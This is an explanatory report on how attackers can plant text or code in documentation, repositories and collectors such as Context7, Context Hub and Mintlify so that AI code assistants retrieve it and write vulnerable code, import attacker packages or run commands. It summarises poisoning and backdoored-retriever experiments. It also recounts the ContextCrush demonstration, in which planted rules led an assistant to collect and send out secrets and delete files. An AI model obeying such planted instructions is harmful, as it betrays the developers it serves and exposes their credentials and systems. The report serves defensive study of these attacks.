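# Who Can Write to the Sources That Code Assistants Retrieve

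## How outside text reaches a code assistant

A code assistant is an AI system that writes or edits code for a developer. The simplest ones complete the line the developer is typing. The most independent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are agents that read a project, edit its files and run commands. All of them depend on a large language model, a program that predicts text from the text it receives. The model's training data doesn't cover changes made to programming libraries after training ended, and it normally doesn't include the developer's private code. Makers fill both gaps with retrieval, in which the assistant looks up outside text as it works and adds it to the model's input beside the developer's question. The added text is called the retrieval context.

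Much of the text that a code assistant retrieves is written by people other than the developer. It comes from documentation, package pages, forum answers, public repositories, company wikis and web pages, and some of these sources accept contributions from strangers. An attacker can therefore try to influence a developer's code by leaving text or code where an assistant will retrieve it, without touching the model or the developer's computer. In this report, "planted text" means material left for that purpose.

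### From a request to code

Suppose a developer types "add card payments to my Flask app" (Flask is a small Python framework for building websites). The assistant turns the request into searches. It might search the project for the existing checkout page, a documentation service for information about a payments library, and the web for a worked example. These searches can return far more text than the model can use, so a component called a retriever ranks the results by relevance to the request and passes on only the top few.

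Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, write these steps in symbols. Let $C$ be the knowledge base, a stored collection of code or documents, and $q$ the query. The retriever selects $K$ candidates, $R_q = \text{Retrieve}(q, C, K)$. A re-ranker then compares each candidate with the query more closely and keeps the top $k$, $E_q = \text{Rerank}(q, R_q, k)$. The model writes the code $y$ from the query and the remaining passages, $y = \text{LLM}(q, E_q)$. If $K = 50$ and $k = 3$, for example, the model receives only three passages from a collection of many thousands of entries. Planted text must be among those three to affect the request, and it must then change $y$ in the way the attacker wants. Gadey and colleagues count an attack as successful only if both happen, as they did in most of their trials.

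Many assistants look up some information through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers an assistant tools or data through it. Context7, a documentation collector from the company Upstash, gathers the documentation of many libraries and serves it to code assistants. According to Upstash, Context7 handles a request by detecting the library in question, pulling its documentation and code examples, filtering them by topic and putting the result into the model's input.

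A developer can use the prompt to ask the assistant to consult Context7. Context7 also suggests adding a standing rule to the assistant's instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, which the assistant reads for guidance when it starts work. The assistant then consults Context7 without being asked, and the developer who wanted card payments does not have to choose the library entry or look at the passages.

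The assistant then adds the passages to the model's input. In 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined assistants that let users attach a file, a repository or a web address. It found that the assistants put the attached material in a message before the user's own. Next, the model writes the payment code, and an agent may go on to install the package that the code needs and run the tests.

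### Stored collections, live pages and local files

How soon an attacker's edit takes effect depends on where the assistant gets its text. It can search a collection that someone built in advance, fetch a page during the task, or open files already on the developer's machine.

When an assistant searches a stored copy of a source, edits to the original have no effect until the collection's owner copies it again. Gadey and colleagues say their attack works only if the victim ingests the affected source and a matching query follows. Under its published schedule, Context7 considers documentation stale after one day for its 100 most popular libraries, 15 days for the top 1,000, 30 days for the top 5,000 and 45 days for the rest, with ten more days for websites. A request for a stale library starts a refresh in the background, but the developer who made the request still gets the old copy. These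 periods don't guarantee a delay, because any logged-in user can refresh most libraries manually.

A live fetch has almost no such delay. According to Anthropic's tool reference, a search in Claude Code returns only titles and addresses. A second tool downloads a page, and for most fetches a separate model call extracts what the assistant asked about. The tool keeps each response for 15 minutes by default, so an edit to a page that already ranks well takes effect at the next fetch, or after the old response expires if the tool still holds it. A new page can take effect only after the search engine lists it.

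OpenAI's *Config basics* says that Codex, by default, answers web searches from an index of results that OpenAI maintains, without opening the pages themselves. An attacker's edit therefore reaches Codex only after OpenAI updates the index, and text that has been removed from a page can remain in the results until then. OpenAI says that this reduces exposure to prompt injection from arbitrary live pages but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Codex switches to live results by default when the developer gives it full access to the machine, so it reads the most current text when it has the fewest restrictions. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) reports another mode, added on 22 June 2026, in which Codex can search live but can open only pages at addresses that the server has approved.

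Files on the developer's machine include the project itself, its instruction files and the packages installed for it. In Alphayellowcat's forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, staff of the code editor Cursor said that its agents now search the files on the machine directly. They also said that the company no longer builds a semantic index, one that matches text by meaning, of customers' code. The agents can therefore find an edit as soon as it is on the disk. An outsider's edit reaches the disk when the developer copies a repository, pulls an update or installs a package, and the text stays there until the developer updates or deletes the files.

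GitLab, a platform for hosting code, indexes a project the first time someone uses its *Semantic Code Search* tool on it. One assistant may therefore read a repository as local files, while another searches the same repository as a stored collection.

### Why reference material can act as instructions

When a code assistant retrieves a page about card payments, the page should only inform the code. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to such an attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls part of the source's content but has no authority over the agent and cannot edit the developer's prompt or the maker's standing instructions to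 the model. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) points out that partial control of a web page, a shared document or the comments on a GitHub issue can be enough for an attack.

Code assistants are vulnerable to outside text because they join the maker's instructions, the developer's request and the retrieved passages into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that all of these tokens pass through the same layers of the network, with no hard boundary between trusted and untrusted text. An assistant can label a web page as reference material, but the labels are also tokens in the same sequence.

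In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, the centre's technical director David C compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and a badly built site runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the form's contents so that the database never runs those contents as a command. This remedy can't be applied inside a language model, because the model only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix, and that developers should work on making attacks less likely and less damaging.

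Researchers have tried to build the missing boundary between instructions and data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models that are now old and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Rewording the prompts and further training did not produce models that separated them reliably and remained useful. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture by rotating the numerical representation of every token that counts as data, so the same word is represented differently in a retrieved page than in an instruction. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training, but the change does not enforce a boundary. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026) still describes models as lacking one. A model may nevertheless ignore an injected instruction, and the same paper distinguishes the presence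 of an injection from the success of an attack.

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and reference material would solve only part of the problem, because a planted code example may contain no instructions. Developers want the model to imitate reference code, so a model that imitates an unsafe example is using the material as they intended.

### What an attacker can aim at

Planted text can aim at vulnerable code, at a dependency that the attacker controls, or at an action by the agent.

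An attacker who wants a code assistant to write vulnerable code plants a working example that contains a security flaw. In the attack that Gadey and colleagues designed, the attacker picks a task that developers are likely to request and a weakness that fits it, then publishes one example that combines them. For instance, a function that opens files suits path traversal, a flaw that lets a visitor read files outside the intended folder. In the Flask shop, the equivalent might be payment code that accepts a forged confirmation. The attacker gains nothing until the developer deploys the code and the attacker finds it, but the flaw can pass for an ordinary mistake.

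Gadey and colleagues describe an earlier attack, ImportSnare, in which the attacker poisons documentation so that the assistant's code imports a dependency (an outside package) that the attacker controls. Every line the assistant writes can then be clean, because the harmful code is in the package. The package runs wherever the developer's program runs, and the attacker can publish new versions of it later.

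The remaining aim is to make an agent do something during the task, such as run a command or send out a password. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a flaw that Maloyan and colleagues documented in GitHub Copilot. Attacker-controlled content in project files, including dependency documentation, could make the agent run arbitrary commands during routine work. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that prompt injection can lead Codex to fetch and follow untrusted instructions, and its *Agent internet access* lists theft of code or secrets as a risk of letting the agent go online. The damage depends on what the agent can access. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats this separately as containment, which concerns the tools, data, credentials and services that the affected process can reach once the injection has worked.

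One attack can mix these aims. Unit 42 simulated a developer who attached a collection of social media posts and asked for code to analyse them. One post contained an injected instruction, and the assistant wrote the analysis with a hidden backdoor that would fetch and run the attacker's commands. The developer still had to run the code, but Unit 42 judged that an assistant with permission to run commands would probably have executed the backdoor with less human involvement. The researchers planted the post themselves, so the case shows that such an attack is possible but not how common it is.

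### Who can write to a source

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* states that an attacker must be able to place content somewhere in the agent's information environment. Some sources are harder to write to than others. A source's write path is the series of steps by which someone's text enters it, including any checks.

Anyone can put up a website, or comment on most public GitHub issues with a free account. Anyone can also propose a change to the documentation of a typical open-source project, but a maintainer has to accept it, so the protection depends on how carefully that maintainer reviews the change. Members can edit a company wiki, and they may include contractors and former staff whose accounts still work. An outsider who wants to change a payment company's own documentation will usually need a stolen account with edit access.

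These degrees apply to a path, and one site can have several paths. On a typical package registry, anyone can publish a new package, but only the maintainers of an existing package can change it. A stored collection adds another path, because somebody decides which originals go into it and when.

### Cost, persistence and reach

Attacker cost is the money, time, accounts and reputation that someone needs to place planted text and get it ranked. Commenting on an obscure GitHub issue takes a free account and a few minutes. But the comment will seldom rank among the best passages for a question about card payments, so getting it ranked may take far more of these resources than writing it.

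Persistence is how long an assistant can still retrieve planted text, including from copies that remain after the original is gone. If a repository's owner deletes it, Context7 keeps serving the last version it indexed. Once a refresh at least a day later confirms that the repository is unreachable, Context7 puts a notice on the library's web page, but a developer who works only through an assistant may never see it.

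Reach is the number of developers whose requests could retrieve the planted text. A public tutorial on card payments in Flask could reach anyone who asks an assistant with web search for that feature, while the same tutorial in a twelve-person company's wiki can reach at most twelve people. The text's subject also limits its reach, because a retriever will rarely select an example about downloading log files for someone who wants to take payments.

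## How much planted text is needed

A single planted example can be enough if the attacker correctly guesses what a developer will ask for, but an attacker who cannot guess may need thousands. Both findings come from experiments in which researchers added the text to the collection themselves, so they show what happens after an attacker has got past any checks the source has.

### The two conditions

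Gadey and colleagues define a successful attack on a query $q_i$ as

$$\text{Succ}_i = \mathbb{I}\left[\,p_i \in E'_{q_i} \;\wedge\; \text{CWE}(y'_i, w_i) = 1\,\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the planted entry and $w_i$ is the weakness the attacker chose. As before, $E'_{q_i}$ stands for the passages the model receives and $y'_i$ for the code it writes. CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of security flaws, and $\text{CWE}(y'_i, w_i)$ equals 1 if the code contains the chosen weakness. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

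Over many queries, the attack success rate is $r \times g$, where $r$ is the probability that the planted text reaches the model and $g$ is the probability that the model follows it once it is there. Suppose 100 developers ask the assistant to add card payments to a Flask app, and it retrieves a planted example containing a flaw for 20 of them, so $r = 0.2$. If the model copies the flaw in 15 of those 20 cases, $g = 0.75$ and the success rate is 0.15.

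### Attackers who know what developers will ask

Gadey and colleagues searched a collection of 12,053 repaired functions from ReposVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. They chose 85 programming tasks, such as letting a user download a log file, and planted one flawed function for each. The planted functions, 65 in Java and 20 in C, made up 0.7% of the collection.

When the researchers submitted a query for each task, all 85 planted functions ranked in the top three results, so $r$ was 1 and the success rate equaled $g$. The success rate was 0.93 for Code Llama 13B (13B means 13 billion parameters), which reproduced 79 of the 85 flaws, and 0.80 for both Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. Rewording the queries made almost no difference. The planted functions all stayed in the top three, and Code Llama reproduced 78 flaws.

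Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a much lower $r$ in an earlier experiment on the same dataset, reported in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. For each query, they added the best-matching vulnerable function to the collection and gave the model only one retrieved example. The secure version stayed in the collection and competed for that one place. The model received a planted function for 38% of queries with JINA, a retriever that compares texts by meaning, and for 5% with BM25, which looks for shared words.

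Lin and colleagues summarise their result as a single poisoned example compromising up to 48% of the generated code. Each query had its own planted example, so no single example accounted for the whole 48%. That figure is the total share of vulnerable code that Code Llama, the worst of the four models, wrote when it used JINA. With nothing planted, Code Llama already wrote vulnerable code for 29% of queries, so the attack added 19 percentage points.

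Lin and colleagues do not report $g$, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If the 62% of queries that missed the planted function still produced vulnerable code at the old rate of 29%, then about 79% of the queries that retrieved it must have produced vulnerable code. The same calculation gives 68% for GPT-4o and 60% for Llama 3 8B. These estimates count vulnerable code whether or not the flaw came from the planted function, but they are not far below the 0.80 to 0.93 that Gadey and colleagues measured, which suggests that the two experiments differ mainly in $r$.

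Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The models in the later experiment received three passages instead of one, and Gadey and colleagues wrote each planted function for its task, whereas Lin and colleagues picked theirs from existing vulnerable code. Gadey and colleagues also made each planted function from a secure one in ReposVul, but they do not say whether all the secure originals were among the 12,053 functions that the retriever searched. Their control run does not settle this, because it added the originals in place of the planted versions. If the originals were missing from the main experiment, there may have been no other function that matched the task nearly as well as the planted one, and an $r$ of 1 is too pessimistic for a source that already contains a good answer.

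### Attackers who have to guess

Lin and colleagues also tested an attacker who cannot see the queries. They sorted the collection into groups of similar functions, picked the most typical functions in each group and added the closest vulnerable example for each. The table compares this attacker with one who knows the query. All results use JINA and one retrieved example.

| Examples planted | Attacker knows the query | Planted example retrieved | Vulnerable code, Code Llama | Vulnerable code, GPT-4o |
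|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 29% | 26% |
| 1 per query | Yes | 38% | 48% | 42% |
| 9 per query | Yes | 42% | 53% | 47% |
| 20% of the collection's size (about 2,400) | No | 9% | 36% | 32% |
| 100% of the collection's size (about 12,000) | No | 42% | 52% | 47% |

One example aimed at a known query did more damage to that query than 2,400 examples planted blindly. The blind attacker had to double the size of the collection to match the retrieval rate of nine well-aimed examples, and the owner would probably notice that.

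Gadey and colleagues measured a milder form of guessing. They kept their 85 planted functions in place and submitted 50 tasks they had not planned for from CyberSecEval, a set of security tests for language models. The tasks involved the same kinds of weakness. The model received a planted function for 8 of the 50 tasks and reproduced the flaw in 6 of those 8. That makes $r = 0.16$ and $g = 0.75$, for a success rate of 0.12, although eight cases are too few for a reliable $g$. The collection's secure functions did not match these tasks either, so the planted functions competed only with loosely related code. With a source that had a good answer to each task, $r$ would probably be lower.

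Many real attackers would fall in between, knowing which library developers will ask about but not the exact question. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *ImportSnare*, tested such an attacker in Python, Rust and JavaScript. The attacker tried to make the model import the attacker's package instead of a well-known one. The team used 80% of a set of real programming questions to choose and tune the planted documents and kept the other 20% for the test. Each planted document had one addition to improve its ranking and another that recommended the attacker's package.

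By default, Ye and colleagues poisoned every document about the library that they retrieved with their practice questions. These documents made up between 0.02% and 2.81% of a collection, and 0.15% for matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The model received ten documents per question, and on average more than seven were planted.

The result still depended heavily on the model. With the matplotlib documents, the attack succeeded on 68% of test questions with GPT-4o mini, 27% with DeepSeek-V3, 10% with GPT-4o and 3% with GPT-4 Turbo. The retriever works the same way for every model, so these differences come from $g$. Only some combinations of library, package name and model reached the success rates of over 50% that the paper's summary gives for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn. No JavaScript attack exceeded 19%, but for every Rust library tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet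 imported the attacker's package on at least half of the questions, and on 96% in the worst case.

The choice of name also mattered. A misspelling of requests, a common Python library for web traffic, failed completely on six of the seven models. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability to correct typing errors. Names that suggested a safer or newer version of the library mostly did better. One name containing the word "malware" still succeeded on more than half of the questions with two of the models.

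The summary also states that the attack can succeed when planted documents make up 0.01% of the collection. That figure comes from a separate run with matplotlib and DeepSeek-V3, and it marks the point above which the success rate began to rise, not the amount needed for a 50% success rate.

Ye and colleagues tuned their documents with one retriever and tested them on others. On GPT-4o mini, success with a false version of pandas, a data analysis library, fell from 36% to 30%, 15% and 1% on three other retrievers. For scikit-learn, a machine learning library, it fell from 45% to 13% on one and to zero on the other two. An attacker who tunes documents this way gains from knowing which retriever an assistant uses. Gadey and colleagues did not tune their functions to any retriever, which suggests that a close match to the task can be enough by itself.

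### An attacker who also supplies the retriever

In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a more powerful attacker, who publishes a tampered retriever on a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. A developer building a retrieval system may download it as an ordinary component. The retriever works normally until a query contains a particular common word, such as "file". It then favours code that carries the attacker's hidden marker, whatever the rest of the query is about.

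When planted code made up about 0.05% of the collection, the tampered retriever put a vulnerable example in its top five results for 51.29% of targeted queries. Models including GPT-4o then wrote vulnerable code in more than 40% of the targeted cases. These figures apply only to an attacker who can tamper with the retriever. Someone who can only edit a documentation page or answer a forum question cannot change how the retriever ranks text, and must make the planted text fit the query instead.

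### How readily models follow planted text

A model can write a flaw that nobody planted. Gadey and colleagues checked this with Code Llama by replacing the planted functions with their secure originals. The model still produced the flaw in question for 25 of the 85 tasks (29%), compared with 93% when it received the planted versions. The planted text therefore accounts for about 64 percentage points of the 93% success rate.

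Most of the planted functions' effect came from the code itself. Gadey and colleagues had added comments that falsely described the functions as safe. When they removed these comments, Code Llama still reproduced 77 of the 85 flaws, two fewer than before. A filter for suspicious instructions or claims would find little in the version without comments.

Some flaws were harder to pass on than others. All three models copied every example of command injection, in which a visitor can run system commands through the program. They copied only half of the examples of unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data. Gadey and colleagues suggest that models more often replace this code with a safer alternative.

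A defence can try to lower $g$ by warning the model. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CodeGuarder, which collects lessons from past vulnerabilities. Each lesson records what the code was for, why it was unsafe and how developers fixed it. CodeGuarder splits each request into smaller tasks and looks up lessons for each one, giving priority to mistakes that models often make. It then places the chosen lessons in the prompt beside the retrieved code. The paper reports average improvements in code security of 31.53% and 21.91% in two poisoning scenarios.

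Gadey and colleagues then tested CodeGuarder against their own attack. It left $r$ almost unchanged, with 84 of the 85 planted functions still in the top three. Its security advice made every model follow those functions less often, but did not reliably outweigh a bad example in the same prompt. The attack's success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.71 for Code Llama, from 0.80 to 0.60 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and from 0.80 to 0.40 for Qwen 3.5. The defence also raised the average time per answer from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds.

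Planted text can also contain an instruction instead of a flawed example. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) asked ten open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters to complete 700 unfinished Flask programs. Each program contained a comment that asked for something insecure. The researchers put the comment directly into the model's input, so their study measures $g$ but not $r$. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completed programs contained a weakness of at least medium severity. For 700 ordinary Python tasks without such comments, the range was 1.7% to 5.1%.

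The comments do not explain the whole gap, as Munir and colleagues acknowledge. Every program in the attack set passed a user's input to a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a security flaw. The prompt also told the models to complete the parts the comments marked, so the models were partly doing what the user had asked. The situation is much the same when a developer tells an assistant to finish all the to-do items in a file, but not when a developer asks a general question and the assistant then retrieves a page with a hidden instruction.

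Within this group, larger models were no safer. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, produced vulnerable code in 84.5% of cases on average, compared with 86.5% for models without that training. Munir and colleagues also tried to catch the flaws afterwards. Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security problems, flagged only about a fifth of the vulnerable programs, while a language model acting as a reviewer flagged about 70%.

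### From test collections to real sources

None of these experiments measured how likely planted text is to enter a source. Gadey and colleagues assume the collection's owner has already copied the planted code, and Ye and colleagues assume something similar about web crawlers. In practice, a maintainer may reject the change, or the collection may never include the page. The chance of entry is multiplied by $r$ and $g$, so a well-guarded source can be fairly safe even if models would follow nearly everything planted in it.

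Percentages such as 0.7% and 0.01% are also poor guides to a real source. Ye and colleagues point out that even planted versions of every relevant document would be a negligible share of a real collection, but that the attack would not weaken in proportion. A planted page about card payments is ranked mainly against other pages about card payments, so a million pages on other subjects make little difference to its rank.

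The test collections probably contained few such competitors. Of the 12,053 functions that Lin and colleagues used, only 2,810 were in Java and 1,777 in Python, and all of them came from past security fixes. Such a collection is unlikely to hold many functions for downloading a log file. A public forum may have hundreds of answers to a common question, which should lower $r$ considerably. The test results are more likely to apply to an obscure library or a company's internal system, where a single page may cover the same question.

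The queries also favoured the attacker, because Gadey and colleagues wrote one for each planted function, describing what the function does. Real developers ask vaguer questions, and an assistant often turns them into its own searches. The test with reworded queries suggests only that the results don't depend on exact wording, because the task stayed the same. An attacker who guesses poorly can probably expect something closer to the $r$ of 0.16 from the 50 unplanned tasks.

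The re-ranker in the system that Gadey and colleagues tested did not keep out any of the 85 planted functions, although Ye and colleagues expect re-rankers to weaken attacks tuned on simpler systems. Both teams tested a single search followed by a single answer, whereas an agent might search again, compare several sources or run the code. Running the code might not expose the flaw, because the planted functions still do what the developer asked for.

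Automated judges decided which code was vulnerable, which adds uncertainty to $g$. Lin and colleagues checked their judge by hand and found it right 77% to 81% of the time. When Gadey and colleagues had a second language model judge the same Qwen outputs, the success rate rose from 0.80 to 1.00 without CodeGuarder and from 0.40 to 0.61 with it. They relied on the stricter judge, but the roughly 20-point gap between the judges is as large as many of the differences between models.

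Most of the models are old or small. Code Llama dates from 2023 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 2024. Qwen 3.5 9B came out in February 2026, but it is small enough to run on a laptop, and Gadey and colleagues switched off its reasoning mode. Ye and colleagues used commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer versions have replaced. None of the models used to measure these success rates was among the strongest available in October 2026, so the values of $g$ may not hold for a current commercial assistant.

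The evidence from newer models and real products is limited to single examples. In July 2026, Munir and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro directly for an insecure feature and it refused, but it wrote the feature when the same request appeared as a comment in unfinished code. Ye and colleagues report that their planted documents also misled the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but they give no success rates because large-scale testing of such tools is difficult. They add that most coding agents draw on files in the developer's own repository, so such an attack is possible if some of those files contain poisoned code.

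## Public documentation and the services that collect it

In a real attack, the attacker has to plant text in documentation that an assistant retrieves. A company can limit who edits its own product's documentation, but a service that gathers documentation for thousands of products depends on people it doesn't know. Some of these services have published submissions with little or no checking.

### Ways into a single documentation site

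Many open-source projects keep their documentation as text files in a public repository. Anyone with a free account can propose an edit through a pull request, a set of changes that a maintainer reviews and accepts ("merges") or rejects. After a merge, the project rebuilds its website from the files and the edit appears under the project's name.

Review is the only real obstacle, and it may not catch the threat. Reviewers of documentation tend to check whether the explanation is clear and whether the example runs. A reviewer who ran a flawed payment example like those of Gadey and colleagues would see a payment go through and might miss the flaw.

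Other sites publish first and review later. The manual for PHP, a language for building websites, has readers' notes beneath its official text, and a community wiki lets members edit the text itself. Protection depends on how quickly somebody notices a bad edit. On Wikipedia this takes a few minutes on average, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The paper examines how an attacker could get material into the data used to train models. Builders of training sets download periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, not the live site, so a bad edit that is live when the snapshot reaches its page stays in the snapshot even after editors revert it.

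A service that copies a wiki for code assistants could likewise keep serving planted text that the wiki's editors removed within minutes. Carlini and colleagues recommend that snapshots either copy pages in random order, so that attackers can't predict when a page will be copied, or hold back new edits until moderators have had time to act. A documentation collector could do the same. Context7's manual refresh instead lets a logged-in user choose when Context7 makes its copy.

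An attacker who steals a maintainer's account can skip the review and merge the change as the maintainer. This takes more effort than a pull request, since the attacker has to deceive or hack a particular person. But the edit appears under a trusted name, so colleagues have little reason to read the page again. A project can protect itself by requiring a second person to approve each change, unless it has only one maintainer.

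### Lapsed domains

Someone can also take over a documentation site without breaking into it, by registering its domain name after the owner stops paying for it. The new owner can then serve different text at the old addresses. Existing links will still work, and any service that has the site on its collection list will copy the new text.

The best-known prices for taking over expired domains come from Carlini and colleagues' study of ten image collections used to train AI models. The publishers distributed lists of web addresses and left users to download the images themselves, so a user could receive a different image from the one the publisher had seen. The team looked up every domain from two data centres in May and again in August 2022, and counted it as expired if all four lookups failed. At the prices Google Domains charged in July 2023, an attacker could have bought enough expired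 domains to control at least 0.01% of each collection for less than $60 a year.

People were also still downloading the collections. The team bought six lapsed domains from each collection, recorded the incoming requests, and returned only a "not found" error. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker with those domains could have poisoned.

To see whether anyone had already done this, they then looked for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed. After comparing how the pictures looked, they found one such domain in one collection. A speculator had bought it and was using it to serve advertisements. They found no cases in a much larger collection.

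The $60 figure applies to image collections, not documentation sites, because an attacker on an image collection can buy whichever lapsed domains hold the most pictures for the money. Reaching the users of one payments library requires that library's domain, and a payments company that is still in business is unlikely to let it lapse. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a speculator has bought the name first, the purchase is often expensive and slow. A more plausible target is an abandoned library that some developers still use. Its old site may have little competition in the assistant's results because nobody has written anything newer about the library.

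Six of the ten image collections adopted the team's proposed defence, a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, so that users can detect whether a picture has changed since the publisher listed it. This would not work well for documentation, which is supposed to change. A collector could instead check whether a site's domain has a new owner before copying the site again.

### A flaw in a shared documentation host

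Many companies rent their documentation site from a specialist host, and a flaw at the host can affect all of them. On 12 November 2025, a customer of one such host, Mintlify, passed the company a warning from outside security researchers. Mintlify stored images and other files for each customer but did not check whose site a file belonged to before serving it. Wang (2025), a co-founder of Mintlify, explains that a file uploaded by one customer could load from another customer's domain.

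The immediate danger was to people viewing the documentation in a browser. Some image files can contain a script, which would have run as if the company had put it there. If the company kept its documentation and its web application on the same domain, the script could have stolen the visitor's login. One of the finders, hackermondev, who describes himself as a 16-year-old high school student, writes in *How we pwned X (Twitter), Vercel, Cursor, Discord, and hundreds of companies* that a victim had only to open one link. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw 6.4 out of 10, a medium score, in its vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-67842* (2025).

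Mintlify blocked the cross-loading of files within 45 minutes of the warning. Two days later the researchers found a way around the fix, which Mintlify closed within 90 minutes. They then found several other flaws. Mintlify (2025) counts five vulnerabilities in total, from medium to critical severity, and says it patched each within hours of discovery. The company paid the researchers about $10,000. After auditing its systems and its customers' files, it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

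One of the other flaws is more relevant to code assistants than the one that made headlines. Mintlify also serves its customers' documentation as plain text and through MCP, and those addresses also allowed access to data across customers' sites. Wang notes that this could not be used to run scripts, because the addresses return raw data. Code assistants read raw text, however, so an attacker might have been able to present their own text to one under a well-known company's domain. Wang's account does not suggest that the company's existing pages would have changed, so the attacker would probably also have had to lead the assistant to a prepared address.

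The researchers also got code in a documentation page to run on Mintlify's own servers, which exposed internal credentials. According to Wang, none of them would have given an attacker lasting access. Mintlify replaced the credentials, then searched all the pages it hosted for malicious code. A developer who allows an assistant to read only a vendor's official documentation domain is therefore also relying on the security of the company that hosts it, and may not know which company that is.

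### Context7 and the instructions that came with a library

Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library on Context7, a service that collects documentation. Whoever registered the library could also fill in "Custom Rules", a field for advice to code assistants about using it. A sensible rule might be to prefer the new version of a function over the old one.

Researchers at Noma Security's Noma Labs found that Context7 passed these rules to assistants exactly as the owner had written them, and named the flaw ContextCrush. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes their demonstration, in which they registered a library, put malicious rules in the field and had an assistant ask about the library. The assistant searched for files where developers keep passwords and keys, sent the contents to a repository that the researchers controlled,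 and then deleted local files on the pretext of tidying up.

Most injected instructions have to be disguised as other content, such as a comment or a line in a tutorial. Context7, by contrast, had a field meant for instructions and delivered them through a server the developer had chosen to connect, so an assistant would have had some reason to treat them as legitimate guidance.

After registering a library, an attacker still has to get developers to ask about it. By generating traffic, Noma's researcher earned the test library a "trending" badge and a place in the "top 4%". The researchers warned that GitHub reputation and Context7's trust scores could also be manipulated. A developer or an assistant choosing between two similar entries may take such a badge as a recommendation, but it measures attention, which an attacker can fake.

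The attack still depended on that choice. As Noma described it, the attack gave the attacker their own entry but no access to those of established libraries. If the developer of the Flask shop had asked for the documentation of a payments library that somebody else had registered, the assistant would not have retrieved the attacker's rules.

Fewer people were at risk than the size of Context7's audience suggests. Infosecurity Magazine reports about 50,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, and more than 8 million downloads of the server. But one developer or automated system can download a program many times, and only people who asked about the planted library would have received its rules.

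Noma reported the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work the next day and on 23 February released a fix that sanitises the rules and adds other safeguards. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

Six months later the flaw received an official CVE number. *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), published on 18 August by NIST, the US standards agency that keeps the national vulnerability database, covers Context7 up to version 2.1.2. Developers who run the server on their own machines can check whether their version falls in that range.

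Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, but VulnCheck, the security company that supplied the entry, scored it 6.4 out of 10, which counts as medium. NIST has not scored it. The components of VulnCheck's score are less reassuring than the total. VulnCheck rated the attack as easy to carry out with only a basic account. It recorded no damage to Context7 itself but high damage to the systems that depend on it, in this case the developer's machine.

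Sanitising the rules removes the easiest route but does much less to protect the documentation itself, which Context7 copies from sources that the library's owner controls. An extra package in an installation command is as hard for a filter to detect as a flawed code example, because installation commands normally name packages. A test of another collector, Context Hub, tried adding a package this way.

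### Context Hub's open registry

Context Hub is an open-source tool that gives coding agents documentation for APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. The AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced it in a letter in his newsletter, dated 6 March 2026 (Downes, *Context Hub*, 2026). Two weeks later the project had 10,636 stars on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. On its introductory page, which the catalogue reproduces, the project invites anyone to contribute documents, including the makers of an API.

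Contributors submit documents to Context Hub as pull requests. Once a maintainer merges a document, Context Hub distributes it, and an agent can search the registry and fetch the document by name. This makes ranking much less of an obstacle than in the earlier experiments. An agent that requests the Python guide to a payments service receives that guide, so if the guide is the planted one, $r$ is close to 1 for every developer who needs it.

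Whether a malicious document gets in then depends almost entirely on the maintainers' review. They had merged 58 of the 97 pull requests they had closed, so strangers' text regularly got in. The merged proposals may all have been honest and useful, however, so these figures do not show how a malicious document would fare.

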